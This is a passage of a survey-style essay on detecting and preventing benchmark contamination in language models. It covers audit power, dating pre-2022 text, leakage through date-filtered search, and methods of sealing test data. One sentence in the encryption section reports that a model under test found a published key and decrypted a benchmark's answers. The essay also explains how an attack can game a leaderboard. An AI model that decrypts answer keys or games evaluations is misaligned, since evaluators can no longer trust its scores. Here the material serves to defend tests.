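LLM Dataset Inference requires an unseen comparison set that closely matches the suspect benchmark, and such a set is itself an uncontaminated reference corpus. An auditor who has one could test the model on it and ignore the benchmark. The audit is still worth doing to decide whether to trust published scores, but it can't replace an uncontaminated corpus.

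The obvious substitutes each have a flaw. Newer text is unseen but differs in topic and style, which made Min-K% look successful. Lau and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their comparison sets. Generated text differs from human text, and a benchmark's training questions may differ from its test questions.

The surest way to get a matched set is to withhold items at random before publication. If a benchmark's makers write 2,000 questions and publish a random 1,000, the two halves differ only by chance, and the unpublished half can serve as the comparison set for as long as it stays secret. This method doesn't work for a benchmark that is already fully public.

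An auditor can at least check how well the two sets of texts match. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, train a classifier to tell the sets apart without giving it any output from the audited model. If the classifier succeeds, a difference in the model's scores between the sets may have nothing to do with training. In their first six main audits, the two sets came from different collections and the classifier ranked about 95% of pairs correctly, so all six failed the check. When they split one collection at random, the classifier did little better than guessing.

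The item-order test avoids this problem because it compares the benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. But it can detect only files that the model was trained on in their published order, probably several times. ConStat still needs reference questions that weren't in the model's training data. If those leaked as well, both scores rise and the excess shrinks.

### Audit power

An audit that is too small can miss leakage even with a perfect comparison set. Audit power is the probability that an audit detects leakage of a given size. Shihab and colleagues show how it depends on the share of exposed items, the number of items, and how strongly the auditor's score separates seen items from unseen ones.

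The separation between seen and unseen items, e, is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. If unseen items average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and seen items average 12, then e is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

If only some of the benchmark's items are exposed, the average score moves by only that share of the difference. With 10% exposed, it moves from 10 to 10.2. The random error in the average of m items is the standard deviation divided by √m, so

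shift in standard errors = exposed share × e × √m

An auditor who accepts a 5% false positive rate flags a benchmark when its average is at least 1.645 standard errors above the clean average. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true shift has to be about 0.84 standard errors higher still, or 2.486 in all with unrounded figures. Therefore

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

With e = 0.5 and m = 1,000, this is 2.486 ÷ (0.5 × 31.6), or about 16%. To find a share of 5%, the auditor would need (2.486 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5))² items, which is nearly 10,000, and few benchmarks have that many.

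| e | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

*Smallest exposed share that an audit finds 80% of the time, from Shihab and colleagues' formula. "None" means that the audit would fall short of 80% even if every item had leaked.*

These figures assume that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. In practice, she estimates it from a comparison set of n clean items, and m in the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1/m + 1/n), so a shortage of clean items limits the audit as much as a shortage of test items. With 1,000 of each, this value is 500, and the smallest detectable share rises from 16% to 22%. With only 250 clean items, the smallest detectable share is 35%, and adding more test items could not bring it below 31%.

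The value of e depends on the form in which the items leaked. Shihab and colleagues gave Pythia-160M, a very small model, extra training that included 200 SQuAD items four times each, and compared it with a copy trained the same way without those items. The scores of seen and unseen items differed by about 1.0 standard deviation when the training text contained exact copies, 0.7 when it contained paraphrases, and 0.44 when it contained questions with shuffled words. When it contained only the answers, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, so an audit of any size based on that score would have no useful power. Larger models may remember more, but a developer may have used each item only once rather than four times.

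### When the formula fails

The formula assumes the average score follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation only for large samples. When e is large, the formula gives a small sample size, for which the approximation is least accurate.

Shihab and colleagues tested this by training six small models on half of a text collection and keeping the other half as clean text. They did this with two collections, and nine of the 12 combinations of model and collection passed the check that the two halves matched. The formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items for detecting an exposed share of 20% with 80% power. At those sizes, the actual power in the nine cases ranged from 1% to 74%. The values of e had held up reasonably well in related experiments, so the researchers suspect that the low power came from the approximation, along with a statistical test that rarely makes false flags. They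 did not isolate the cause.

A simulation of the actual audit replaced the formula. The program draws scores at random from items known to be seen or unseen, mixes them so that 20% come from seen items, and runs the same statistical test the auditor will use. It repeats this many times at each sample size, picks the smallest size that reliably gives 80% power, and confirms the choice on data it hasn't used. For one model, the formula produced a sample size of 17 items, which gave 61% power, and the simulation produced 48, which gave 90%. In eight of the nine cases, the simulation's sample sizes gave between 79% and 92% power. In the ninth, the program recommended no size, while the formula's recommendation of 22 items gave 1% power.

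The formula did better with larger samples. In three other runs it gave sample sizes of 208, 301 and 371 items, and each fell within the range where the audits reached 80% power. The estimates that a 16% share can be detected with 1,000 items and a 5% share with 10,000 are therefore reasonable rough guides, but an auditor who has the necessary data should run a simulation instead.

An outsider auditing a commercial model usually can't run the simulation or measure e, because both require items the model is known to have seen and matched items it is known not to have seen. She can only assume a value of e and report what her audit would have found if that assumption were right.

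### What "no evidence of leakage" means

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 items with e = 0.5 and a well-measured clean average, and finds no sign of leakage. She would have had an 80% chance of detecting a leak of 16% of the items, but slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a leak of 10%. So she has good evidence against widespread leakage but almost none against the leakage of a few dozen items.

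How much the result should change her mind also depends on what she believed before. If she had thought it equally likely that 16% of the items had leaked and that none had, a negative result would lower her probability of leakage from 50% to about 17%. If the test had only 30% power, a negative result would lower it only to about 42%.

A negative result also applies only to the kind of leakage that the method can detect. Oren and colleagues ran the item-order test on four public models and found little evidence of leakage. They concluded that most of the benchmarks had probably not appeared in the training data more than two to ten times, so the data could still have included a single copy, a paraphrase or a set of answers. A negative result from ConStat means only that the model's score isn't unusually high compared with those of other models. The items may still have been in the training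 data. No audit of training can reveal answers that a model looks up on the web during the test.

Auditors should therefore report the smallest share of exposed test items they could have detected, the size and source of the comparison set, and the form of leakage they tested for. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the benchmark is clean or the audit was too weak to find leakage. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data still provide better evidence than any statistical method they tested.

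## The case for relying on dated text

Records of when a text was stored are also better evidence of who wrote it than the statistical features of its prose. If an archive stored a page in 2015, no language model of 2026 wrote it, however human that model's prose. Detectors need retraining and retesting whenever models change, but a sound date from 2015 will be as good evidence in 2040 as it is now.

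Suppose an editor collects 10,000 pages that seem to date from before 2022, and 50 of the dates are wrong. If 24% of those 50 pages are generated, the corpus contains 12 generated pages, or 0.12%. Even if all 50 were generated, the share would be 0.5%. By comparison, 3.1% of the pages were generated in the corpus of the editor who filtered undated pages with a detector that catches 90% of generated text. Selecting pages by date also keeps human writing that a detector might reject for its formulaic style.

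Many researchers already select text by date. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection for testing detectors in eight languages, takes its human samples only from public internet sources published before 2022. The programmer John Graham-Cumming runs lowbackgroundsteel.ai, a catalogue of collections from before generated text spread, whose name refers to pre-war steel. One entry is a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, which the *DetectRL-X* rule would exclude. The catalogue helps editors find old text, but they still have to check the dates and choose a cutoff date.

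### Proving that a text is old

A text's not-after date is the date by which records prove it existed. The date printed on a web page isn't proof, because the site's owner can set it to anything. The editor needs a witness, an independent organisation whose own records show that the text existed at a given time.

| Record | How it gives a not-after date | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Web capture | An archive downloads the page and stores it with the time | The replayed page may include parts that the archive captured later |
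| Registry entry | A preprint server or a registry of journal articles logs each submission | The entry may cover only the title and abstract, or an earlier version |
| Printed deposit copy | Publishers send new books to a national library, which logs their arrival | A scan or a later edition may differ from the printed copy |
| Cryptographic timestamp | A service signs a fingerprint of the file together with the time | Somebody had to request the timestamp at the time |

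To timestamp a file cryptographically, its owner first runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The owner sends the fingerprint, without having to share the text, to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result with a secret key. Years later, anyone with the file can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. Some services also combine thousands of fingerprints into one and publish it in a public ledger that many organisations copy, so that no single company can change the date afterwards.

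All these records date a particular version of a text. If an archive captured an article in 2018 and the publisher rewrote it in 2024, the 2018 date applies only to the old wording. The editor should therefore copy the text from the archive instead of using the archive's date for the live page. She should also keep only the article itself. Archives often store a page's main file and its other components at different times, so a page from 2018 can appear with a news box from 2023.

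### Why twenty captures can count as one witness

The number of independent organisations that recorded a text's date matters much more than the number of captures. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an archive's dates are wrong because of a faulty clock, a software error or tampering. Twenty captures from that archive don't reduce the chance much, because the same fault could affect all twenty. If a second organisation has its own record, also with a 1% chance of error, and its errors are independent of the archive's, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01%. The second record may add no protection if it was copied from the first.

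A program called Dendro applies this rule. A small dataset made with it in August 2026 contains 5,034 records from arXiv, a server where scientists post papers, often before a journal publishes them. Dendro marked 2,500 of the records as predating 2021. arXiv is the only source of evidence for the dates of all 5,034 records, so a mistake by that one organisation could shift every date.

For one paper from June 2017, Dendro gives a 99.5% probability that a person wrote the text. The program calculates such figures by mixing two cases, one in which the date is sound and one in which it tells us nothing. A simple version is

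probability of human origin = w × h + (1 − w) × b

where w is the probability that the date is sound, h is the share of text from that date that people wrote, and b is the share to assume without a date. Dendro treats one arXiv registration as odds of about 670 to 1, so w is 99.85%. It assumes that 0.4% of text was already machine-generated in 2017, so h is 99.6%. If b is 50%, a value chosen here for illustration, the result is 0.9985 × 0.996 + 0.0015 × 0.5, or 99.5%. A text with no records has a w of zero and simply gets the general rate b, so a lack of records doesn't count as evidence that a machine wrote it.

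Dendro also gives a 90% interval, which for this paper runs from 85.2% to 99.7%. The interval is wide because no second organisation confirms the date. This explains why Dendro's developer found that an editor could keep no records if the expected share of generated text was limited to 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. At a limit of 20%, the editor could keep 2,790.

The calculation evidently uses the low end of each interval. At the central estimate of 99.5%, papers like this one would contain about 0.5% generated text and meet a 1% limit. At the low end, the expected share is about 15%, which exceeds the 10% limit, but the 20% limit would still admit all 2,500 old records and 290 doubtful ones. The zero therefore reflects a lack of corroboration, and nobody found generated abstracts among the old papers. According to the developer, adding records from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl to those from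 arXiv would raise the low end above 95%.

A figure of 15% also describes the risk poorly, because almost none of the old abstracts are machine-generated if arXiv's dates are reliable, but a large part of the collection could be if they aren't. An editor would learn more from separate estimates of the chance that the dates are unreliable and the contamination to expect if they are reliable.

Some of the dataset's dates are later than they need to be. arXiv numbers papers by the month of first submission. A paper on "gap-planar graphs" has a number from August 2017, but its not-after date is 28 February 2019. The later date probably belongs to a revision. It is safer if the dataset contains the revised abstract, since the 2017 number dates only the original wording.

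### Where to put the boundary

Even an accurate date on a text rules out only the generators that didn't exist yet. Milička and colleagues note that language models could not write long coherent texts on their own until about the time of GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in February 2019. Its successor, GPT-3, went on sale in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

| Latest date allowed | Machine-written text that could still be present |
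|---|---|
| End of 2018 | Machine translations and pages that software filled in from templates |
| End of 2020 | The same, plus text from GPT-2 and from GPT-3's first users |
| End of 2021 | The same, plus another year of text from GPT-3 |
| 29 November 2022 | The same, plus text from commercial writing tools that spread during 2022 |

Dendro sets its cutoff at the end of 2020. Wu and colleagues set theirs at the end of 2021, as did Visokay and colleagues for their old web pages. The study of admissions essays included text up to ChatGPT's release.

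Nobody has a good measurement of how much generated text these later boundaries let in. Pangram 4 flagged almost none of Visokay and colleagues' old web pages, but its predecessor missed text from davinci-002 in Dolezal and colleagues' tests. Milička and colleagues describe that model as having all the characteristics of the original GPT-3, so if Pangram 4 has the same weakness, it could have missed the kind of generated text that existed before 2022. A better reason to expect little generated text is that few people had access to GPT-3 before November 2021, when OpenAI removed its waiting list.

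The risk also depends on the kind of writing. Marketing copy was one of the first things companies used GPT-3 for, and Wu and colleagues' six kinds of text include pages written to rank well in search engines. The end of 2018 would be a safer cutoff for those pages than the end of 2021. The choice between the two dates hardly matters for court judgments or private letters.

A recent cutoff date does not exclude machine translation, which was on the web long before GPT-2. When Milička and colleagues chose Czech texts to compare with models' writing, they left out all translations because translators might have used software. Text generated from templates is an even older problem in some places. A program had created most of the articles in the Wikipedia for Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, years before GPT-2, so a corpus of everything in it from before 2019 would be mostly template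 text.

The end of 2021 seems a reasonable cutoff for English news and essays. An earlier cutoff would remove a little more generated text, but it would also remove years of human writing and make the corpus less like current usage. Where translated or templated text is common, excluding particular sources will remove more of it than choosing an earlier year.

### Tests from after the training cutoff

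Evaluators also use dates in the opposite direction, looking for test items newer than a model's training cutoff to find ones it hasn't seen. White, Dooley and colleagues' *LiveBench* (2024) is a test of 1,000 questions in six subject areas, based on sources including recent competition problems, news articles and film synopses. The plan is to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test changes roughly every six months. New questions stay private for a month.

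LiveCodeBench instead labels each programming problem with its release date, so an evaluator can select the problems released after each model's training cutoff. *SOD* (2026), a paper on training small models, describes version 6 as containing 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, or about 44 a month. For a model with a cutoff at the end of January 2025, about 130 are new. If the model solves half of those, the 95% interval for its score is about 8.5 percentage points either way. Version 6 has no new problems for a model with a cutoff after April 2025.

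Models often score lower on problems from after their cutoff. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about one point higher on competition problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, on a seven-point scale. For OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the difference was about 0.4 points. Leakage or harder problems in 2025 could explain these gaps.

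The published cutoff may also be earlier than the model's newest training data. Developers train a model in stages, and *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the cutoff usually refers to the first and largest stage. The paper reports a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on a physics olympiad held in July 2025. The model's stated cutoff was January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026 and could have used the olympiad problems in a later stage of training.

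In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a possible case of GPT-4o having been trained on text from after its stated cutoff of October 2023. The model normally answered that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend allowing a few months after the stated cutoff or, to be strict, using the release date. This works as long as the developer doesn't change the model afterwards and the model can't look up the answers.

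### Why an old text is easier to prove than a new one

An archive's record shows that a text existed by a certain day, which is all an editor needs to rule out later generators as its source. But an evaluator who wants an unseen test item needs proof that the content did not exist before a certain day. No archive can provide that, because most text is never archived, and a missing record may only mean that nobody stored the page.

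Problems in a new mathematics competition can be similar to ones posted online years earlier. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, test models on competitions as soon as the problems come out, and say that this effectively eliminates the risk of contamination. Competition organisers also check that their problems are original. But Balunovic and colleagues list older posts on Quora and Mathematics Stack Exchange that resemble problems in the 2025 AIME, an American competition. A model could have learned the method, or even the answer, from one of those posts.

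A text has a provable earliest date if it contains something nobody could have known before that date. A report of Tuesday's football score can't have been written on Monday, except by a lucky guess. A question about that score is therefore provably new, which is never true of a geometry problem. Adding an unpredictable number to a test file, such as a published lottery result, would show that somebody assembled the file after the draw, but the questions in it could still be old.

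Events are good material for new questions, but those questions test knowledge of the news or the ability to forecast it. For mathematics and programming, evaluators have to rely on the problem-setters' originality and on searches for similar older problems. These searches can find a match but can't prove that none exists.

### Later information in date-restricted searches

Forecasting tests depend on both kinds of date. Waiting for events can take months, so researchers often ask a model about past events and let it search only pages from before the question opened. Many enforce this with a search engine's date filter.

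In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters with 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and from DuckDuckGo, and had a language model score each page for later information. The model's scores matched human scores on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the disagreements were small.

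| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the date limit | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017, for example, included launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it included a report of the launch that the question was about. Another page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own date would not have caught the problem. Sometimes an omission was enough to reveal later information, as when a timeline of relations between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

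The leaks made forecasts look much better. El Lahib and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions from 2025, a model scored 0.24 with no search, 0.24 with clean pages, and 0.11 with the pages that contained strong hints or answers. The researchers had chosen questions for which a page gave the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

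For questions that opened in 2021, about 46% of the pages contained later information. A corpus editor who used the same filter to collect "pre-2022" prose would get many pages partly written later, perhaps with a model. The share may be lower for less newsworthy subjects, but a copy stored in 2021 avoids the problem.

Some forecasting researchers use several safeguards together. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters results by date, has a language model check the remaining pages for later information, limits the dates its other tools can reach, and blocks the sites that announce the outcomes. El Lahib and colleagues recommend either stronger safeguards of this kind or searching only stored copies of the web.

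Even when researchers use stored copies of old pages, clues about later events can remain. Search engines rank old pages by current interests. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with Covid-19. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher can already know the answer only if it is "no".

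However, leaked knowledge doesn't always improve the forecasts. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studied a model that read central-bank documents to help estimate current economic figures. A separate test detected later knowledge in the model, but the researchers found no measurable gain in forecasting accuracy from it.

### Models trained only on old text

If the dates are right, a model trained only on text from before a given year can't have been trained on benchmarks written later. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call such models "contamination-free by construction". They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on English text from before 1931 and gave it Python programming problems with a few worked examples. It solved only some very simple problems, by writing one-line programs or making small changes to the examples, but it could hardly have memorised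 the solutions.

Some of the dates were wrong, though. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, and an earlier version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. Levine and colleagues attribute this kind of leakage to wrong dates in catalogues and to introductions and footnotes that later editors added. They also found that modern text-recognition software, which uses a language model to read scanned pages, sometimes inserts modern facts. These leaks hardly affect the programming test, but they would spoil a test of whether the model could have predicted events of the 1930s.

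*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces two leaks in TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, to misdated journals. The model's main collection dates some journals by the year the series began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 passed the filter. Through these volumes, the model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

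The measured leakage was small. One version of TypewriterLM gave correct information about 0.6% of 1,168 events after its cutoff. But it did so for only 20.3% of the events before the cutoff, so the test is not very sensitive. Dividing 0.6 by 20.3 suggests that about 3% of the later events were in its training data. The true share would be higher if the data covered those events less fully than the earlier ones, and lower if some of the correct answers were guesses.

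Catalogues of old Chinese books are less help, because the open collections give no publication dates. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a model on text written before 1840 and at first dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The corpus contained very little text from after 1644, yet it contained more than 2,600 mentions of an emperor's reign that lasted from 1875 to 1908.

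Liu then had a language model classify most of the books by title, category and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs with signs of later origin. A search of the cleaned corpus for the same signs found almost nothing, but only because Liu had already deleted the paragraphs containing them. A search for other signs found at least four books from after 1840 and, in a single medical classic, 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor. The four books make up 0.05% of the corpus, and Liu has no total for the rest of the later text.

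In one test of the finished model, Liu measured how well it predicted a history of the Qing dynasty compiled after the dynasty fell. Compared with a modern model, its average surprise per character was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, while other modern models showed almost no difference. That is good evidence that the training data contained little about the later period, but none of Liu's tests detected the late books and notes that the search had found in the corpus.

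## The case for sealing evaluation data

An evaluator who seals new test questions can keep her own access records from the day she writes the questions, whereas an editor who dates old text depends on records that other people happened to keep. The evaluator stores the questions where few people can reach them and logs every person and program that opens the file. If somebody later asks whether a model could have trained on a particular question, she can check the log instead of looking for traces in the model.

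A complete log covers every item, whereas an audit of 1,000 items can easily miss a leak of 100. The log also needs no token probabilities or comparison set. Sealed questions stay useful longer than new public ones. LiveBench has to keep replacing its questions, so scores from different years come from different tests. A set sealed in 2026 could still test a model in 2030, if the seal holds and the answers don't reach the model some other way. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five routes for such leakage, and holding out the test set closes only one.

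### Methods of sealing

The methods differ mainly in whom the evaluator has to trust.

| Method | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|
| Marker string in a public file | Every developer to filter out marked files, and everyone who copies the items to keep the marker |
| Encrypted file with a public key | Everyone who decrypts the file not to repost it or train on it |
| Public questions, with answers on the owner's server | The owner to score fairly, and developers not to work out the answers and train on them |
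| Secret questions sent to a developer's server | The developer not to keep the questions |
| Secret questions and a model on the owner's computer | The owner to run the test properly and, if the model is private, not to copy it |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, the cloud company, and the authors of any code that nobody else inspected |
| Third-party custodian | The custodian's staff and security |

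Since 2022, the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, have contained a unique string of characters so that developers can filter them out of training data. Other benchmarks adopted similar markers, and many included the BIG-bench string in theirs so that existing filters would catch them. It is doubtful whether this worked. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, models including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string. Each probably trained on a document that contained it, though that could have been a blog post about markers. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company doesn't filter by marker. It searches for the text of benchmark questions instead, which also catches copies without a marker.

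A marker can also reveal a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, attaches one to every unpublished item and checks whether a model's output contains it, allowing for small errors. But the same marker appears in the benchmark's public files, so a model could have learned it there. A separate marker for the private items would make it clearer whether they had leaked.

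Encryption protects a file from crawlers even if developers do no filtering. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends putting test data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password beside it, under a licence that forbids redistributing altered versions. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically. The method assumes that developers want clean tests and that leakage is accidental. It doesn't stop someone who wants the answers. In 2026, a model under test found a published key and decrypted the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*.

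A benchmark owner can publish the questions, keep the answers on a private server, and score the predictions people submit. Jacovi and colleagues point out that developers can still label the public questions themselves, perhaps without knowing they belong to a test. Researchers also avoid such servers. For five datasets with leaderboards, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose makers had used the unprotected development questions instead of submitting results.

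If the questions are secret too, the owner has to run the model on them herself. She can do this on her own computer if the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. With most commercial models, she has to send the questions to the developer. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, under terms that didn't rule out training on them. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the owner can't easily check that nobody logged them by accident.

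### Secure hardware and custodians

Secure hardware lets the owner test a private model without showing the developer her questions or receiving a copy of the model. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts a protected area, called an enclave, it encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, computes a fingerprint of the software running there, and signs the fingerprint with its key. The owner and the developer compare this fingerprint with the fingerprint of software they have already inspected. If the two match, each sends encrypted files to the enclave, which runs the test, releases the results, and shuts down.

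*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports the first test of a company's private model on another organisation's secret benchmark. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before the test. Staff at AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, encrypted the questions and judged the model's answers.

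The design also lets a developer black out code it won't show. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. In the pilot, this was too difficult to do for all of Google's code, and AVERI knowingly accepted that some of it ran without inspection or an approved list.

The pilot also required more trust in Google than the design is meant to require. An enclave protects its users as long as the chip maker and the cloud company don't collude against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what software was running. The pilot shows that the procedure works with a commercial model, but a test on another company's cloud would give the benchmark's owner better protection.

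The cost of using secure hardware has fallen sharply. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in an enclave without a graphics processor, which cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Newer graphics processors have a secure mode, and Rajore and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1% when they used it with Llama 2. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

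Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. In secure multi-party computation, the owner's and developer's computers exchange encrypted messages and calculate the result together, without either learning the other's data. Rajore and colleagues measured 12.3 seconds per item with this method and 0.05 seconds with secure hardware. At those speeds, the 5,153 items in their Llama 2 test would take nearly 18 hours with multi-party computation and under five minutes with secure hardware. The two computers would also exchange about 199 terabytes of data. The fast version of multi-party computation also assumes that both sides follow the protocol honestly.

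A third-party custodian can hold the questions, run the tests and keep the access log. The advantage is that an organisation with no stake in the scores decides who gets access and how often. Custody isn't automatically safer than secure hardware, since an employee can copy a file. In the strongest arrangement, the custodian holds the questions and runs the tests in a secure hardware enclave, so that its staff can't copy the model either.

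### Commitments

Outsiders can't see whether the owner of a secret test changes the questions after learning how a model did. A cryptographic commitment lets them check later. It uses a hash function, as do the timestamps that prove a file's age.

1. The owner finishes the test file and adds a long random number to it.
2. She computes the fingerprint of the result and publishes only that.
3. She tests models while keeping the file and the number secret.
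4. When she retires the test, she publishes both.
5. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that she hasn't changed the file.

The random number prevents anyone from guessing the file's contents and checking the guess against the fingerprint. If the file contained only the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, there would be about a million possible files (2^20), and a laptop could compute all their fingerprints in seconds and see which one matched. With a long random number in the file, there are far too many possibilities to try.

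A matching fingerprint can't show that a person wrote the questions, that the answers are right, or that nobody else had a copy. A dishonest owner could also commit to ten tests and later reveal only the one that favours a particular model. Owners should therefore register their commitments in a public list, where outsiders can count them.

Outsiders also need to know that the committed file is the one she used. Rajore and colleagues suggest having the enclave check the file against the published fingerprint before the test. Schnabl and colleagues' system publishes the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions with the score, so readers can confirm that the score came from that model and test.

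### Why a sealed test wears out

A test becomes less reliable as its owner returns more scores, even if nobody ever sees the questions. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one developer privately tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the best result. Suppose a developer did the same with a sealed test of 1,000 questions, and every variant's true accuracy was 70%. Chance would typically move each score by about 1.4 percentage points. If it affected the variants independently, the best of the 27 would score about 73% on average, and the best of 1,000 would score nearly 75%. Either would average 70% on new questions. The gain would be smaller in practice because real variants of one model make many of the same mistakes.

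A participant can gain much more by using earlier scores to design the next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each of these sets is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the final set should get about 61% right, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on any other questions.

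Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, returns a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is one point and a team's best score is 70%. A submission that scores 70.6% gets "70%", and one that scores 71.4% gets "71%" because the Ladder also rounds. This hides the small chance differences that the attack depends on. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to achieve by luck, so an attacker receives few new scores.

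Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that error by ten but raises the Ladder's worst-case limit on error by only about a quarter. Honest participants lose little. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition, only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But a participant can weaken the protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the owner must write about ten times as many if someone has ten accounts.

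*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, in which a server compares each result on the sealed data with the result on data the participant already has. If the two are close, the server returns the participant's own figure, which reveals almost nothing about the sealed data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the sealed result with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. The server stops answering when the budget runs out.

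To evaluate a language model, the benchmark's owner could give participants half of the benchmark and seal the other half. If a model scored 80% on the public half and 79% on the sealed half, the owner would report 80%. If it scored 80% and 70%, the owner would report a figure near 70%, which would use up one of the limited number of such replies.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data, where no program's true accuracy can exceed 50%. An analyst had 10,000 examples to learn from, another 10,000 held out, and 10,000 meaningless measurements of each example. She selected 500 measurements that seemed to predict the labels in both sets, then scored the resulting program on the same held-out examples. With an ordinary holdout, the program scored over 63%. The reusable holdout kept the program from fitting chance patterns in the held-out data and gave a valid estimate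 of its accuracy.

Those settings were looser than the mathematical guarantee requires. To keep the error within five points for 100 submissions at 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires more than five million questions. An owner with 1,000 questions can still use the method as a sensible precaution, but she should also limit submissions and leave some questions unscored until the end.

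### Sealed stores for the future

An owner can also seal human work before anyone knows which tests will use it. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, copied its active public projects as they stood on 2 February 2020 to create the Arctic Code Vault. It put the copy on film designed to last for centuries and stored the reels in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The code is old enough that language models can have written hardly any of it, though it must include routine code that programmers generated with simpler tools.

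GitHub made the Arctic Code Vault to preserve software. It would be a poor source of unseen test items because the same code stayed on the public internet.

An evaluator who wants human-written text that no model has trained on could seal unscanned letters, or essays from supervised sessions along with their drafts and session records. With 5,000 essays, for example, she could divide them at random into ten boxes of 500, publish a fingerprint of each box, and open one a year. An auditor who suspected that a model had trained on an opened box could use an unopened one as the matched comparison set. Text from today's models is also worth depositing, labelled with the model and the prompt, because people building detectors in the future will need examples from models that no longer run.

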